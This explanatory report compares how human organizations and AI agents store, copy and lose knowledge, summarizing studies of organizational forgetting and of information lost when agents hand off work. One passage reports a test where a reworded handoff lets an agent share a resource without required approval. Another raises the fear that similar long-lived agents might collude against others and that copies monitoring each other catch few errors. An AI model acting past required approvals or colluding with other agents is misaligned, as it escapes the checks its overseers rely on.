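# How copyable, persistent memory changes learning and coordination among AI agents

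## Where organizations and AI agents keep what they know

Organizational learning is the process that turns experience at a task into knowledge that changes how an organization later performs. People hold much of that knowledge, so the organization can lose it when they leave. An AI agent (a program in which a large language model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) keeps what it knows in computer files. Whoever runs the agent can copy those files exactly, share them with other agents and keep them indefinitely.

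An engineer who has spent four years on one company's software may know that the version number of its programming interface appears in the client library, the server code and the documentation, and that changing one without the others can break customers' programs. If she resigns without writing this down, a colleague may later change one without knowing about the others.

GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, describes an AI code reviewer that saves what it learns for later agents. The agent reads a proposed change from an experienced developer, sees the same number change in three files, and saves a short note with the rule, the file and line where each number appears, and the reason the numbers must change together. The next agent to work on that code receives the note along with its instructions. Before relying on the note, the agent checks it against the cited lines and stores a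 corrected version if it no longer holds. The note may still be in use months after the session that produced it ended. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, also persist after a session, and anyone with the file can copy them exactly.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the engineer could have left a note and the company could wipe the agent's notes. Organizations and agents can both keep knowledge in several places, and a lot depends on which one they use.

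### Places in an organization

Park (2023), in *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare*, reviews research since 1990 and names five places where know-how from experience ends up: individual employees, routines, tools, culture, and the shared knowledge of who knows what. A routine is a repeated pattern of tasks that several people perform together, such as an emergency unit's way of treating its patients. Culture includes simple things such as a common vocabulary. According to Park, learning becomes organizational only once it reaches one of the other four places, because what only an individual employee knows is lost when that employee resigns.

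When manufacturing plants added a second shift made up mostly of newcomers, the new shift matched the productivity of the existing one very quickly. Much of what the first shift had learned was already in the machines and procedures. Know-how fades in most of the organizations that researchers have measured, but how fast it fades can depend on where it is kept. Park reports that in one manufacturer's supply chain, knowledge in technology faded least and knowledge in individuals most, with routines in between.

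Organizations also keep knowledge in written records, though firms can be careless with them. When the piano maker Steinway decided to bring back a discontinued model, it discovered that it had no blueprints or other records of how to build the piano.

Knowledge of who knows what, which researchers call transactive memory, is the least visible of these. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, define it as a shared system that people in a group develop to encode, store and retrieve knowledge in different domains. It grows in a loop. When someone answers a question about sampling correctly, her colleagues start to trust her on the subject. They bring her the next sampling problem and any news about sampling, so she becomes more of a specialist. Researchers look for three signs that a group has developed transactive memory: its members remember different things, trust each other's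 knowledge, and work together smoothly.

Such a system is valuable and hard to move. Argote and Ren imagine a market research team in which one person handles sampling and analysis, another writes the questions and a third runs the survey. If the question writer joins a different team, her new colleagues may expect her to handle sampling too, which would make her less effective than she was, even though she writes questions as well as ever. Transactive memory depends on particular people, so turnover damages it. A routine copes fairly well when members leave and others replace them, because it sets out steps without naming who performs them.

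### Places in an AI agent

An AI agent keeps what it knows in fewer places than an organization does, and an engineer can identify each one. The weights hold the language, programming and general knowledge of the world that the model learned in training. The model reads them when it runs, and an engineer can copy them like any other file. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, points out that nobody can delete a fact from the weights the way one deletes a row from a database. Engineers can edit facts in place, but editing many of them makes the model forget other things.

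The context is the text a model has in front of it while it works, including its instructions, tool results, and its own earlier replies. It disappears when the session ends. The model also tends to underuse information in the middle of a long context.

A memory store holds records outside the model's weights, which an agent can read back into its context in later tasks. GitHub's note about version numbers is an entry in one. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three operations on such stores. Formation selects what is worth keeping from the agent's experience. Evolution fits new entries in with old ones by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what has little use. Retrieval puts entries relevant to the present task into the context, and a stored note has no effect until then. Evolution can also happen between tasks, as in Anthropic's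 product announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which describes a process called "dreaming" that reorganizes the store between sessions and extracts lessons that several agents have in common.

Agents can also save a procedure that worked, often as code, and run it again. Ding and colleagues separate these stored skills from remembered facts. The model weighs a fact as evidence but acts by running a skill, so a skill that no longer fits the situation can do damage directly.

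Deleting an entry from a store often leaves behind the summaries and search indexes that software built from it. Researchers have given this problem little attention. Of the works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 269 deal with retrieval, 66 with forgetting, and 27 with any way of rolling back a bad record or its effects.

Organizations, by contrast, lose knowledge easily and struggle to copy it, above all the knowledge that lies in how people, tasks and tools work together. Argote and Ingram (2000) argued in *Knowledge transfer* that this kind is the hardest to transfer because it is the least likely to fit a new setting.

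| Where the knowledge sits | Writing | Reading | Copying | Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Practice, teaching, watching others | Asking them, or giving them the work | Slow and partial, through training | Forgetting or departure |
| Routines | Repetition by a group | Carrying out the steps | Teaching the steps to another group | Disuse or deliberate change |
| Records | Someone writes them | Someone looks them up | Exact | Loss or destruction of every copy |
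| Tools | Adjusting machines and software | Using them | Exact for software, costly for machines | Scrapping or replacement |
| Who knows what | Working together | Taking a question to the right person | Very hard; a new group mostly has to rebuild it | Turnover |
| Weights | Training | Running the model | Exact | No clean way to remove one fact |
| Context | Instructions, tool results, replies | The model reads it at each step | Exact | End of the session |
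| Memory store | The agent, or a process between sessions | Loading entries into the context | Exact | Easy for one entry, hard for everything derived from it |
| Stored skills | Saving a procedure that worked | Running it | Exact | As for the memory store |

### Four properties, four cases

When people say that AI agents "don't forget" or "learn as one", they usually have four different properties in mind at once.

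The argument for fully automated firms, staffed by AI agents alone, depends most on exact copying. An operator can start a second copy of a model with exactly the same weights, though the copies may have different contexts and memories. Memory stores can also be duplicated. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that a customer can export. But a copy includes only what was stored when it was made, so it won't have what the original learns the next day.

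A persistent record outlasts the session that produced it, and someone decides how long it lasts. According to GitHub's documentation, the company's system deletes any stored entry that goes unused for 28 days, and the 28 days may start again when an agent checks the entry and uses it.

Agents have a shared memory when several of them read from one memory store, write to it, or both. A new entry is then available to every agent that reads from the store, whereas a copied memory, like a photocopied notebook, has to be updated separately.

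Finally, AI agents don't retire or leave for a better job, so none of them departs with knowledge that only it had. Their operators can still shut them down or replace them with newer models, so the absence of departures depends at least as much on the operator's decisions as on the technology.

A workforce of AI agents can have no turnover in the ordinary sense and still learn nothing from its work. Suppose a company answers its customers with a thousand identical copies of one model and keeps no memory store. Whatever a copy works out is lost when its context ends. Unless the company trains a new model on the transcripts, the thousandth conversation about a faulty product will go no better than the first.

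A single agent with a long private memory is a different case. It might, for example, have assisted the same researcher for two years and kept notes on all of that work. Its advantage comes from having kept those notes and from nobody having switched it off. In this it resembles a veteran employee, whose colleagues learn only what the veteran tells them. The researcher could copy the agent's notes, which is impossible with a veteran's memory, but this makes no difference until someone does it.

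If models from three different developers use one store, they share a memory even though their weights differ and they aren't copies of each other. When the operator replaces one of them, its notes stay for the successor, much as a good filing system serves an office through several generations of clerks. But the successor may interpret an old note differently than its author would have, because the author's ability to interpret it was in the old model's weights.

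Copies of a model have a use for transactive memory once their memories diverge. Identical copies with no memories don't need it, because they all know the same things. But suppose an operator sets one copy to work on billing software and another on a search engine, and gives each its own memory store. After six months, the two still have the same weights and training, but each has experience the other lacks, so a question about billing should go to the copy that has worked on it.

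### Local, shared and hybrid memory

An operator with a team of agents has to decide which agents may read and write each store. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements, and the rule about version numbers can illustrate how they differ. In this example, three agents work on the same codebase. One writes the code, one reviews it, and one keeps the documentation. The reviewer discovers the rule.

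Under local memory, each agent has a private store that the others can't open. The reviewer will have the rule next time, but the agent that writes the code will learn it only if the reviewer sends a message while they are working together. Under shared memory, all three agents use a single store, and any of them can retrieve the rule in its next task from among everything else stored there. Hybrid memory keeps some material private and shares the rest. In the version that Wu and colleagues built, each agent's record of particular tasks stays private, while general procedures and statistics about the team go into a common pool. The reviewer's account of that afternoon's change would stay in its private store, and the rule would be available to every agent.

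Commercial systems already combine shared and private memory. GitHub shares facts about a codebase with every user of its memory feature who has access to that code, but keeps each user's personal preferences for that user alone. Anthropic gives the example of a read-only store for the whole organization alongside a store for each user that agents can read and write. Other vendors advertise shared memory as a feature. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a system that gives a team's agents common access to chat history, code and documents. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) covers a similar product.

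It is harder to show that sharing memories helps than the marketing suggests. In a randomized comparison by GitHub, developers accepted 90% of its coding agent's proposed changes when the agent had memories and 83% when it had none. Memory helped, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of reading other agents' notes from that of an agent reading its own.

Wu and colleagues compared the arrangements directly. They gave teams running on one model, Qwen3-32B, a sequence of 100 coding tasks, and scored them on the quality of the work and of the communication between agents, averaged over the whole run. Local memory scored 49.43, shared memory 48.62 and hybrid memory 46.92. The same model without any memory system scored 48.01, so shared memory raised the score by about 0.6 points and hybrid memory lowered it by about 1.1. Wu and colleagues attribute local memory's lead to the agents' different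 roles, since a lesson from debugging may not help, or may even hinder, an agent whose job is to divide up the work. The gaps are small and come from one model on one kind of task, so they are weak grounds for ranking the three designs, but they do count against the assumption that wider sharing always means more learning.

The same system keeps a written transactive memory. Each agent has a profile listing its specialities, estimated proficiency at each type of task, history of working with others and overall success rate. The system also records which line-ups have suited which tasks, and consults all this when it assigns roles. A human group builds up such knowledge by working together and has trouble passing it on, but an operator could give this file to a new team on its first day. However, the file would be accurate only for agents with the same weights and memories as the ones it describes,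 which is the same problem the market researcher had.

These properties raise three fears about such agents. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes on the same cases, so having one check another may catch few of them. Long-lived agents that closely resemble each other may come to act in ways that benefit them jointly at other people's expense, without any explicit agreement. And if no agent leaves and every lesson is kept, capability may keep growing with nothing to limit it.

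## How fast human organizations forget, and how much turnover explains

The expectation that know-how will accumulate if no agent ever leaves is based on the belief that human organizations forget because their members leave. Researchers have tested this belief in shipyards, an aircraft plant and ambulance companies. They disagree about how fast organizations forget, in one case about the same shipyards. Their estimates of how much turnover (members leaving and being replaced) contributes to this forgetting range from nothing detectable to well over half.

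### A stock of knowledge that shrinks

The learning curve is the usual tool for measuring what an organization learns from experience. It relates the labor needed to build one unit of a product to the number of units built so far. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Benkard traces the curve to T. P. Wright's 1936 paper on aircraft. Wright's estimates led engineers to expect the inputs required for an aircraft to fall by 20% with every doubling of cumulative output.

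The learning curve gives every past unit the same weight. An aircraft built in the first year of a program counts as much toward today's skill as one finished last week, even if everyone who built the earlier one has retired.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, replaced cumulative output with a stock of knowledge that can shrink:

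K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the knowledge stock at the end of month t, q(t) is that month's output, and λ is the retention rate, the share of the stock that survives one month. The equation also holds for the month before, and the one before that, so one can substitute it into itself repeatedly:

K(t) = q(t) + λq(t−1) + λ²q(t−2) + λ³q(t−3) + …

Output from n months ago therefore has a weight of λⁿ. If λ is 1, nothing fades and the stock equals cumulative output, as in the ordinary learning curve. If λ is 0, only the current month's output counts.

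Suppose a shipyard produces 10,000 tons of shipping a month and retains 75% of its stock of knowledge, measured in tons of output, from one month to the next. Its stock is 10,000 after the first month, 17,500 after the second (three quarters of 10,000, plus another 10,000) and about 23,100 after the third. The stock rises by less each month and approaches a ceiling of 40,000, while cumulative output keeps growing by 10,000 a month. If the yard stops work when its stock is near 40,000, the stock falls to about 30,000 after one month and 22,500 after two.

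Nobody can observe this stock directly. Researchers infer it from production, by adding it to an equation that explains output by labor and capital:

ln q(t) = a + α ln L(t) + β ln C(t) + γ ln K(t−1)

L is labor, C is capital, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when the knowledge stock grows by 1% and labor and capital stay the same. The equation uses the previous month's stock, because the current month's stock would include the output being explained. The researchers then find the values of λ and the other parameters that best fit the production record.

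This works only if output has been uneven. A yard might have had the same workforce, the same equipment and nearly the same cumulative output in two different months, one after a busy spell and the other after a slack one. If its workers produced more after the busy spell, recent experience was worth more than old experience, and λ is below 1. Perfectly steady production provides no such pairs of months to compare. Benkard remarks that data from a smooth military program might fit a 20% learning rate and a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting equally well.

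Anything that makes old experience less useful lowers the estimate of λ, even if nobody has forgotten anything. In this literature, "forgetting" refers to a pattern in output, and most of the later disputes are about what caused that pattern.

### The Liberty ships

During the Second World War, 16 American yards built large numbers of Liberty ships, which were cargo vessels. The yards all used one standard design, so researchers could compare them. Argote and colleagues used monthly data from 13 of the yards, and also asked whether yards learned from each other.

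They estimated λ at 0.75, with an interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. On this estimate, a yard that stopped building would lose half its knowledge stock in under two and a half months and have 0.75¹², or 3.2%, left after a year. Small differences in the monthly rate compound over a year. With λ at 0.90, 28% would remain, and the two ends of the interval give 0.6% and 14%.

These are shares of the stock, not of productivity. Output depends on K raised to the power γ, so a yard that had lost nearly all of its stock would still build ships, but each one would take more labor.

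To test whether departures caused the forgetting, Argote and colleagues added each yard's hiring and separation rates to the equation. If workers had taken knowledge with them when they left, yards should have been less productive when turnover was high. The estimate of λ should also have risen toward 1, because the equation would now account for that loss separately. But the two rates explained no significant part of productivity, and λ came out at 0.70, slightly lower than before.

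Argote and colleagues explained this by noting that the jobs were standardized and took little skill, so a yard could easily replace one worker with another. They suggested other ways the knowledge might have been lost. Workers who stay can forget what they don't practice, and know-how becomes obsolete when products or methods change. Organizations also lose records or never make them, as happened with Steinway's discontinued piano.

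The yards appeared to lose knowledge very quickly, and the loss had no detectable connection with who left. If both findings held, they would be strong evidence against the premise that without departures there is no forgetting. Both have since come into doubt.

### Thompson's return to the archives

Some of the "learning" whose persistence researchers tried to measure in the wartime Liberty shipyards may not have been learning. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), the economist Peter Thompson used records in the National Archives to gather new data on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. Estimates of how fast the yards learned turned out to be sensitive to the investment data. This is what one would expect if yards were getting better equipment while their workers gained experience, because an analysis that omits the equipment credits the workers with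 all of the improvement. Part of the measured productivity gain had also come at the expense of quality.

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used archival data to estimate the rate of forgetting. The estimated rates were much lower than those in earlier work and may well have been zero.

The archival data made it possible to adjust for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that takes on an unfamiliar type of vessel will need more labor per ton for a while. If the analysis treats all tons alike, the yard appears to have become less productive, and the equation can account for that only with a lower λ, even though the yard may have lost none of its knowledge about building Liberty ships.

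In the best-known case of organizational forgetting, one estimate has a yard losing a quarter of its knowledge every month, and another suggests it may lose none. Thompson had the richer data, so it would be unwise to rely much on the figure of 0.75. The revision also changes what the finding on turnover means. If the yards forgot next to nothing, there was almost no loss for departures to explain. The yards would then be an example of an organization that could hire and lose workers without forgetting much, rather than one that forgets for reasons other than turnover.

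### Lockheed's airliner

The strongest evidence that organizations forget comes from Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard obtained figures for the direct labor that went into almost every one. Demand for airliners was erratic in those years, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Forgetting is easier to see when production is this uneven.

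The ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes very well, with labor falling by about 30% for each doubling of cumulative output. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Labor per plane then rose to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. An ordinary learning curve cannot produce such a rise.

Benkard considered other explanations. Machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but production was very low then, and labor per plane peaked more than two years later. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on its books, labor per plane should have been highest when output was lowest, but it peaked along with output. The cost of speeding up the line explained very little. A simpler possibility fits better. From 1978 Lockheed was building a shorter version, the L-1011-500, alongside the original, and making two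 models at once may have been inefficient. But labor per plane kept climbing for about two years after the new version arrived, even though the mix of models was no more complicated than before and output was rising.

Allowing the stock of experience to shrink over time explained more than three quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve had left unexplained, and it added only one parameter. Benkard first estimated monthly retention at 0.952. The estimate rose to 0.960 once the equation allowed for experience with one version of the aircraft being only partly useful for the other, about 70% by Benkard's estimate. Over a year, that correction raises the surviving share of the stock from 55% to 61%. Ignoring the differences between two variants of one aircraft, built on one production line, had made forgetting look faster, and the mix of vessels may have had the same effect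 in the shipyards.

A retention rate of 0.96 a month means much slower forgetting than the 0.75 reported for the shipyards, but the loss is still substantial. On Benkard's estimates, if Lockheed had built nothing for a year, it would have kept about 61% of its experience, and the next plane would have taken about 36% more labor (0.61 to the power −0.63, the exponent of the learning curve). Benkard also calculated that the same number of planes, all of one model, would have averaged 373,700 hours each at 20 a year and 324,600 hours at 40 a year, because less experience is lost when the planes are built faster. Under the ordinary learning curve, the pace would have made no difference.

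Benkard expected turnover to be an important cause. Workers hold most of the experience in building aircraft, and a company that lays people off in a slump often can't rehire them when orders return. But the data cover planes, not workers, and Benkard acknowledges that they can't show how much of the loss came from individuals forgetting. Workers might well forget, since some assemblies take up to four weeks and they rarely repeat a given task.

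Moving workers between jobs can have many of the same effects as turnover with very few departures, which makes it even harder to tell how much forgetting turnover explains. Under the "bumping" rule in its contract with the machinists' union, Lockheed had to fill openings from within wherever it could, and in a layoff senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones. A single opening could set off as many as ten changes of position. Suppose a worker who has spent three years on fuselage panels moves to wiring. The worker is still at Lockheed, but somebody else has to learn the panel job.

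Some economists who have worked in the aircraft industry doubt that forgetting is the right explanation. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1980s. The three asked whether workers and managers forget when an assembly line slows down or whether other disruptions are to blame, and concluded that forgetting matters less than people had thought. Lockheed still paid for extra hours, but plant-wide totals can't show whether forgetting caused them, however well the equation fits.

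### Ambulance crews, followed one by one

Working out how much of this forgetting turnover explains takes data on individuals. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses records of about 613,000 ambulance calls to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005 to reconstruct how much experience each paramedic had at any moment. It measures performance from 2001 onward by the time between the alert and the patient's arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Shorter times are better for a given injury and treatment.

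Ambulance work suits the question unusually well. A dispatcher sends whichever unit is near and free, so patients don't choose their paramedic and the best crews don't systematically get the easiest or hardest cases. Each run is also tied to a particular paramedic, whereas factory products can rarely be traced to individual workers.

David and Brachet pointed out what the older equation takes for granted. With a single λ for the whole organization, the experience of someone who resigned last year is worth exactly as much today as the equally old experience of a colleague who stayed. Their version separates the two:

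K(t) = λₛ × (past experience of those who stayed) + λₗ × (past experience of those who left) + (new experience of those who stayed) + μ × (new experience of newcomers)

If λₛ and λₗ are equal and μ is 1, this equation reduces to the old one. If λₗ is lower than λₛ, departures make the company lose more knowledge than it would through ordinary forgetting.

They found that companies kept 77% of the value of a paramedic's past experience from one quarter to the next if the paramedic stayed, but only 37% if the paramedic had left. Over a full year, that comes to about 35% and 2%. These rates are quarterly, so they aren't directly comparable with the monthly rates for ships and aircraft. The estimates of μ were too imprecise to show whether a newcomer's runs added less to the company's experience than a veteran's did.

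The same study also casts doubt on the other half of the shipyard result. Like Argote and colleagues, David and Brachet ran a test that treated each company as a single unit and included its hiring and separation rates as variables. When they controlled for differences between service areas, neither rate had a significant effect, and estimated retention was 0.70 a quarter whether or not the rates were included. But the paramedics' individual histories showed that turnover mattered a great deal, so the company-level test had missed its effect.

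Two otherwise identical companies can have the same turnover rate but lose different amounts of experience if one replaces a paramedic with ten years on the job and the other replaces someone who joined in the spring. A null result for turnover rates, in shipyards or anywhere else, is therefore weak evidence that departures are harmless. Nor does it show that departures did hidden damage in the shipyards, where the jobs were simpler and where, on Thompson's figures, there may have been no loss to explain.

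David and Brachet attribute about 62% of organizational forgetting to turnover and 38% to the decay of individual skill. These percentages divide the loss that occurs when a company replaces an average paramedic with someone who has no experience. In any one quarter, a company replaces only some of its staff while the knowledge of everyone else also fades, so the 62% figure does not mean that a company with no turnover would forget 62% less.

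These estimates suggest that turnover explains roughly a quarter of the forgetting. With their usual turnover, the companies retained about 70% of their stock of experience each quarter. If everyone had stayed, they would have retained 77%, the rate for paramedics who remained. The quarterly loss would have fallen from 30% to 23%, and after a year without new experience, 35% of the stock would have been left instead of 24%.

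| Work | Retention rate | Monthly equivalent | Left after a year without new experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, original estimate | 0.75 a month | 0.75 | 3% |
| Liberty ships, archival data | Possibly 1 | Possibly 1 | Possibly all |
| L-1011 airliner | 0.96 a month | 0.96 | 61% |
| Ambulance companies as a whole | 0.70 a quarter | 0.89 | 24% |
| Paramedics who stayed | 0.77 a quarter | 0.92 | 35% |
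| Paramedics who left | 0.37 a quarter | 0.72 | 2% |

Paramedics who stayed also lost skill. When David and Brachet analyzed individuals instead of companies, they estimated that a paramedic retained 71% of their stock of experience each quarter, and that each additional day since the last injury call added about a second to the next one. By these estimates, a paramedic who attended no injury calls for a year would keep about 26% of that stock and take about two minutes longer on an average run. As in the shipyards, the loss of stock is larger than its effect on the work. The delay could matter to a bleeding patient, but the paramedic would still be far from a beginner's level.

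A manager can't treat turnover and skill decay in the same way. David and Brachet note that flexible schedules may persuade paramedics to stay, while strict ones that avoid long gaps between shifts keep their skills fresh. A company that worries only about resignations could keep its workers but let their skills decline.

### What would be left to lose if nobody left

Human organizations can forget even when nobody leaves. The ambulance companies would have kept losing almost a quarter of their knowledge stock every three months even with no staff turnover. How much an organization would forget without departures depends on the work.

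Turnover comes closest to fully explaining forgetting where performance depends on what particular people have learned and the organization has little else to rely on. Ambulance companies are an example. Emergencies are unpredictable and the nearest crew has to go, so a company can't compensate for an inexperienced paramedic by saving difficult cases for a better one. David and Brachet argue that if the company also fails to write down what its crews learn, newcomers have no body of knowledge to draw on and those who stay have nothing to refresh their memories.

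Standard procedures weaken the link between turnover and forgetting. Argote and colleagues offered this explanation for the shipyards, and a study of retail stores provides more direct evidence. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed the stores of a large American retail chain for 48 months. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's prescribed procedures, and higher turnover did no measurable damage in stores that followed them closely. Because all the stores belonged to one company and sold the same kind of goods, this comparison is better evidence about procedures than a comparison of ships with ambulances. However, managers who enforce procedures may also be better at other things.

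Research on individual skill finds that people forget fixed sequences of steps, such as a protocol, especially quickly when they don't practice them. So the routines that protect an organization against resignations are also the ones its remaining members are most likely to forget through disuse, unless the steps are on paper or in a machine.

Changes in technology make departures less harmful, but they don't make forgetting less common. If a new method is about to make a veteran's experience worthless, the company loses little when the veteran retires, because it would have lost the value of that experience anyway. Lockheed's second model had a similar but milder effect. About 30% of what the company knew about building the first version didn't apply to the second, and keeping every worker in the same job would not have changed that.

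A team of AI agents has an advantage over a human team beyond not losing members. A model's weights don't degrade between tasks, so an agent that hasn't handled a certain kind of case for a year is no worse at it for lack of practice. Lack of practice may explain most of what the paramedics who stayed were losing. Agents can still lose useful knowledge when their experience no longer fits the work, or when someone deletes records or never makes them.

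## What AI agents lose although no one leaves

Most of what an agent learns on a job stays in its context, which has limited space, and little of it reaches the weights. When a long task fills the context, or when one agent takes over from another, the agent usually writes a short summary and the work continues from that. The rest of the history is no longer in the context, though the operator may keep a log of it.

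A summary can weaken an instruction as well as omit a fact. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a test in which one AI agent reviews a request, such as one to share a resource, and finds that an approval is missing. A second agent then has to choose an action based on a handoff (a note that passes the work on), without seeing the full policy. If the handoff contains an explicit block, the second agent should choose a permitted fallback, but a caveat alone doesn't stop it. Once "sharing requires approval" has become "approval may be outstanding", the second agent can go ahead without any sign that the wording has changed.

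Uncertainty can disappear in a similar way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may have several plausible hypotheses when the next step requires a single answer. The agent passes on one, and the next agent may treat it as settled.

These accounts explain how handoffs go wrong, but measuring how much information handoffs lose is harder. When a successor fails on a real task, nobody can tell whether its predecessor knew the answer and left it out or never knew it.

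### One agent with eight lives, or eight agents with one

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by using 56 small worlds whose rules form a complete list of checkable facts. Each world is a text program that an agent plays like a game. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has first made one further move. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the life ends. The agent wins after four correct completions.

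The agent starts without knowing any of this, including the goal. Five marks on the screen show its progress, and its score for a life is the highest mark it reaches, from 0 to 5. Every world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts, starting values and winning moves. Each new life uses a new version, so a note that states the rules helps the next player far more than a list of winning moves, which is nearly useless.

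Each world also comes with a designer's note that states all of its rules in at most 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the note and in 0.6% without it. So 300 characters are enough for everything a player needs, and an agent that keeps failing does so mainly because it doesn't know the rules.

Liu compared two ways of playing eight lives. In one, a single agent plays all eight and keeps the whole history in its context. In the other, eight agents play one life each. When an agent's life ends, it writes a note of up to 300 characters, which is all the next agent starts with. All eight run on the same model.

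The table gives average scores. The averages for the chain and the single agent cover lives five to eight, after each has had time to learn.

| Model | Told nothing | Chain of eight agents | Single agent | Told the rules | Learning lost in the chain | Single agent's life that matches the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
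| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share of learning lost is the gap between the single agent and the chain, divided by the single agent's gain over an agent that knew nothing. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent gained 2.45 marks and the chain scored 0.64 marks lower than the single agent, so 26% of the learning was lost.

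All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent, by margins too large to attribute to chance. By its eighth life, the chain had usually reached the level that a single agent reached in about its fourth, and it was still improving. Models that learn well aren't necessarily good at passing on what they learn. GPT-5.6 Luna learned more from its own history than GPT-6 Luna did, but lost a much larger share of that learning in the chain.

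### Where the loss arises

When work passes along a chain, a new agent takes over, a short note replaces the history, and each note after the first draws on an earlier one. Liu used two more chains to separate the effects of these changes.

In one of them, each new agent receives the complete record of all earlier lives, with every screen and every action but none of the reasoning behind the actions. In the other, each new agent still plays from a 300-character note, but whoever writes the note can read the complete record first. Call the single agent's score M, the score with the full record F, the score with notes based on the record C, and the score of the ordinary chain R. Then

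M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first bracket is the loss from changing the agent, since both sides have the full history. The next is the loss from fitting that history into 300 characters once. The last is the additional loss from summarizing repeatedly, because the two chains differ only in what the writer can see.

Liu ran all four arrangements with three models, each on the ten worlds where its loss was largest. In marks, the losses were:

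| Model | Whole loss | Changing the agent | Summarizing once | Summarizing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Replacing the agent caused no measurable loss. With GPT-6 Astra, the newcomers did slightly better than the agent that had been there throughout. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Terra is too imprecise to rule out a real loss, but nothing here resembles what the ambulance companies lost when a paramedic left. Unlike a paramedic, an agent can give its successor a complete record of its work. On this evidence, a team could replace every member after every life and lose nothing, as long as the newcomers read the whole record and it fits into a context. Eight short games fit, but several years of work on a large codebase may not.

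Repeated summarizing caused most of the loss for the two strongest models. Notes of the same length, written with access to the full record, recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. They recovered only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, partly because it was worse at summarizing a full record.

These percentages may be somewhat too high because Liu selected worlds where the chain had fallen furthest behind. Some of that gap was probably bad luck, which any second attempt would partly undo. Across all 56 worlds, notes based on the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61%.

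The world with the dials suggests why rewriting does so much harm. Suppose the first agent presses a button and its life ends three moves later. It may reasonably write that the button is dangerous. The second agent then avoids the button and learns nothing about it. An agent that could compare several lives might notice that the button always earns the first mark, and that lives end only when nobody completes the operation in time. But no agent wrote down the observations needed for that comparison, because none knew they mattered.

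The notes fit this account, since the chain usually preserved conclusions but rarely reached new ones. When GPT-6.1 Sol's note had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. When a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. The chain also lost more when a rule took longer to discover. It lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 marks in worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 marks in worlds that took longer or that the agent never solved.

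More capable models still have this problem. The two strongest models lost the most in worlds where an agent has to work out the meaning of an indicator from several configurations. The weaker models couldn't learn those worlds even with their full history, so they had little to hand over. They lost the most in worlds that were easy for the stronger models.

Better instructions to the writer helped little. With notes limited to 300 characters and the ordinary request, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 on its ten hardest-hit worlds. It scored 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters helped much more. The score rose to 3.83, probably because the note had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

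Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agent's context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Liu argues that this costs only storage, but running a model to read the record each time also costs money. The chains that used full records cost several times more to run than the ordinary ones, so Liu ran them mostly on the worlds with the largest losses.

Many existing systems keep a running summary and fold each new stretch of work into it, which is the method that did worst here. How much they lose is an open question. Liu's worlds are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. The paper cites an experiment by KC and Budathoki, who interrupted coding agents in the middle of software repairs and had successors take over. Notes from the first agent saved the successor work but had less effect on whether it succeeded. A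 successor can recover much of a programmer's knowledge from the code, but the rules of Liu's worlds aren't shown on the screen.

### People who leave messages for each other

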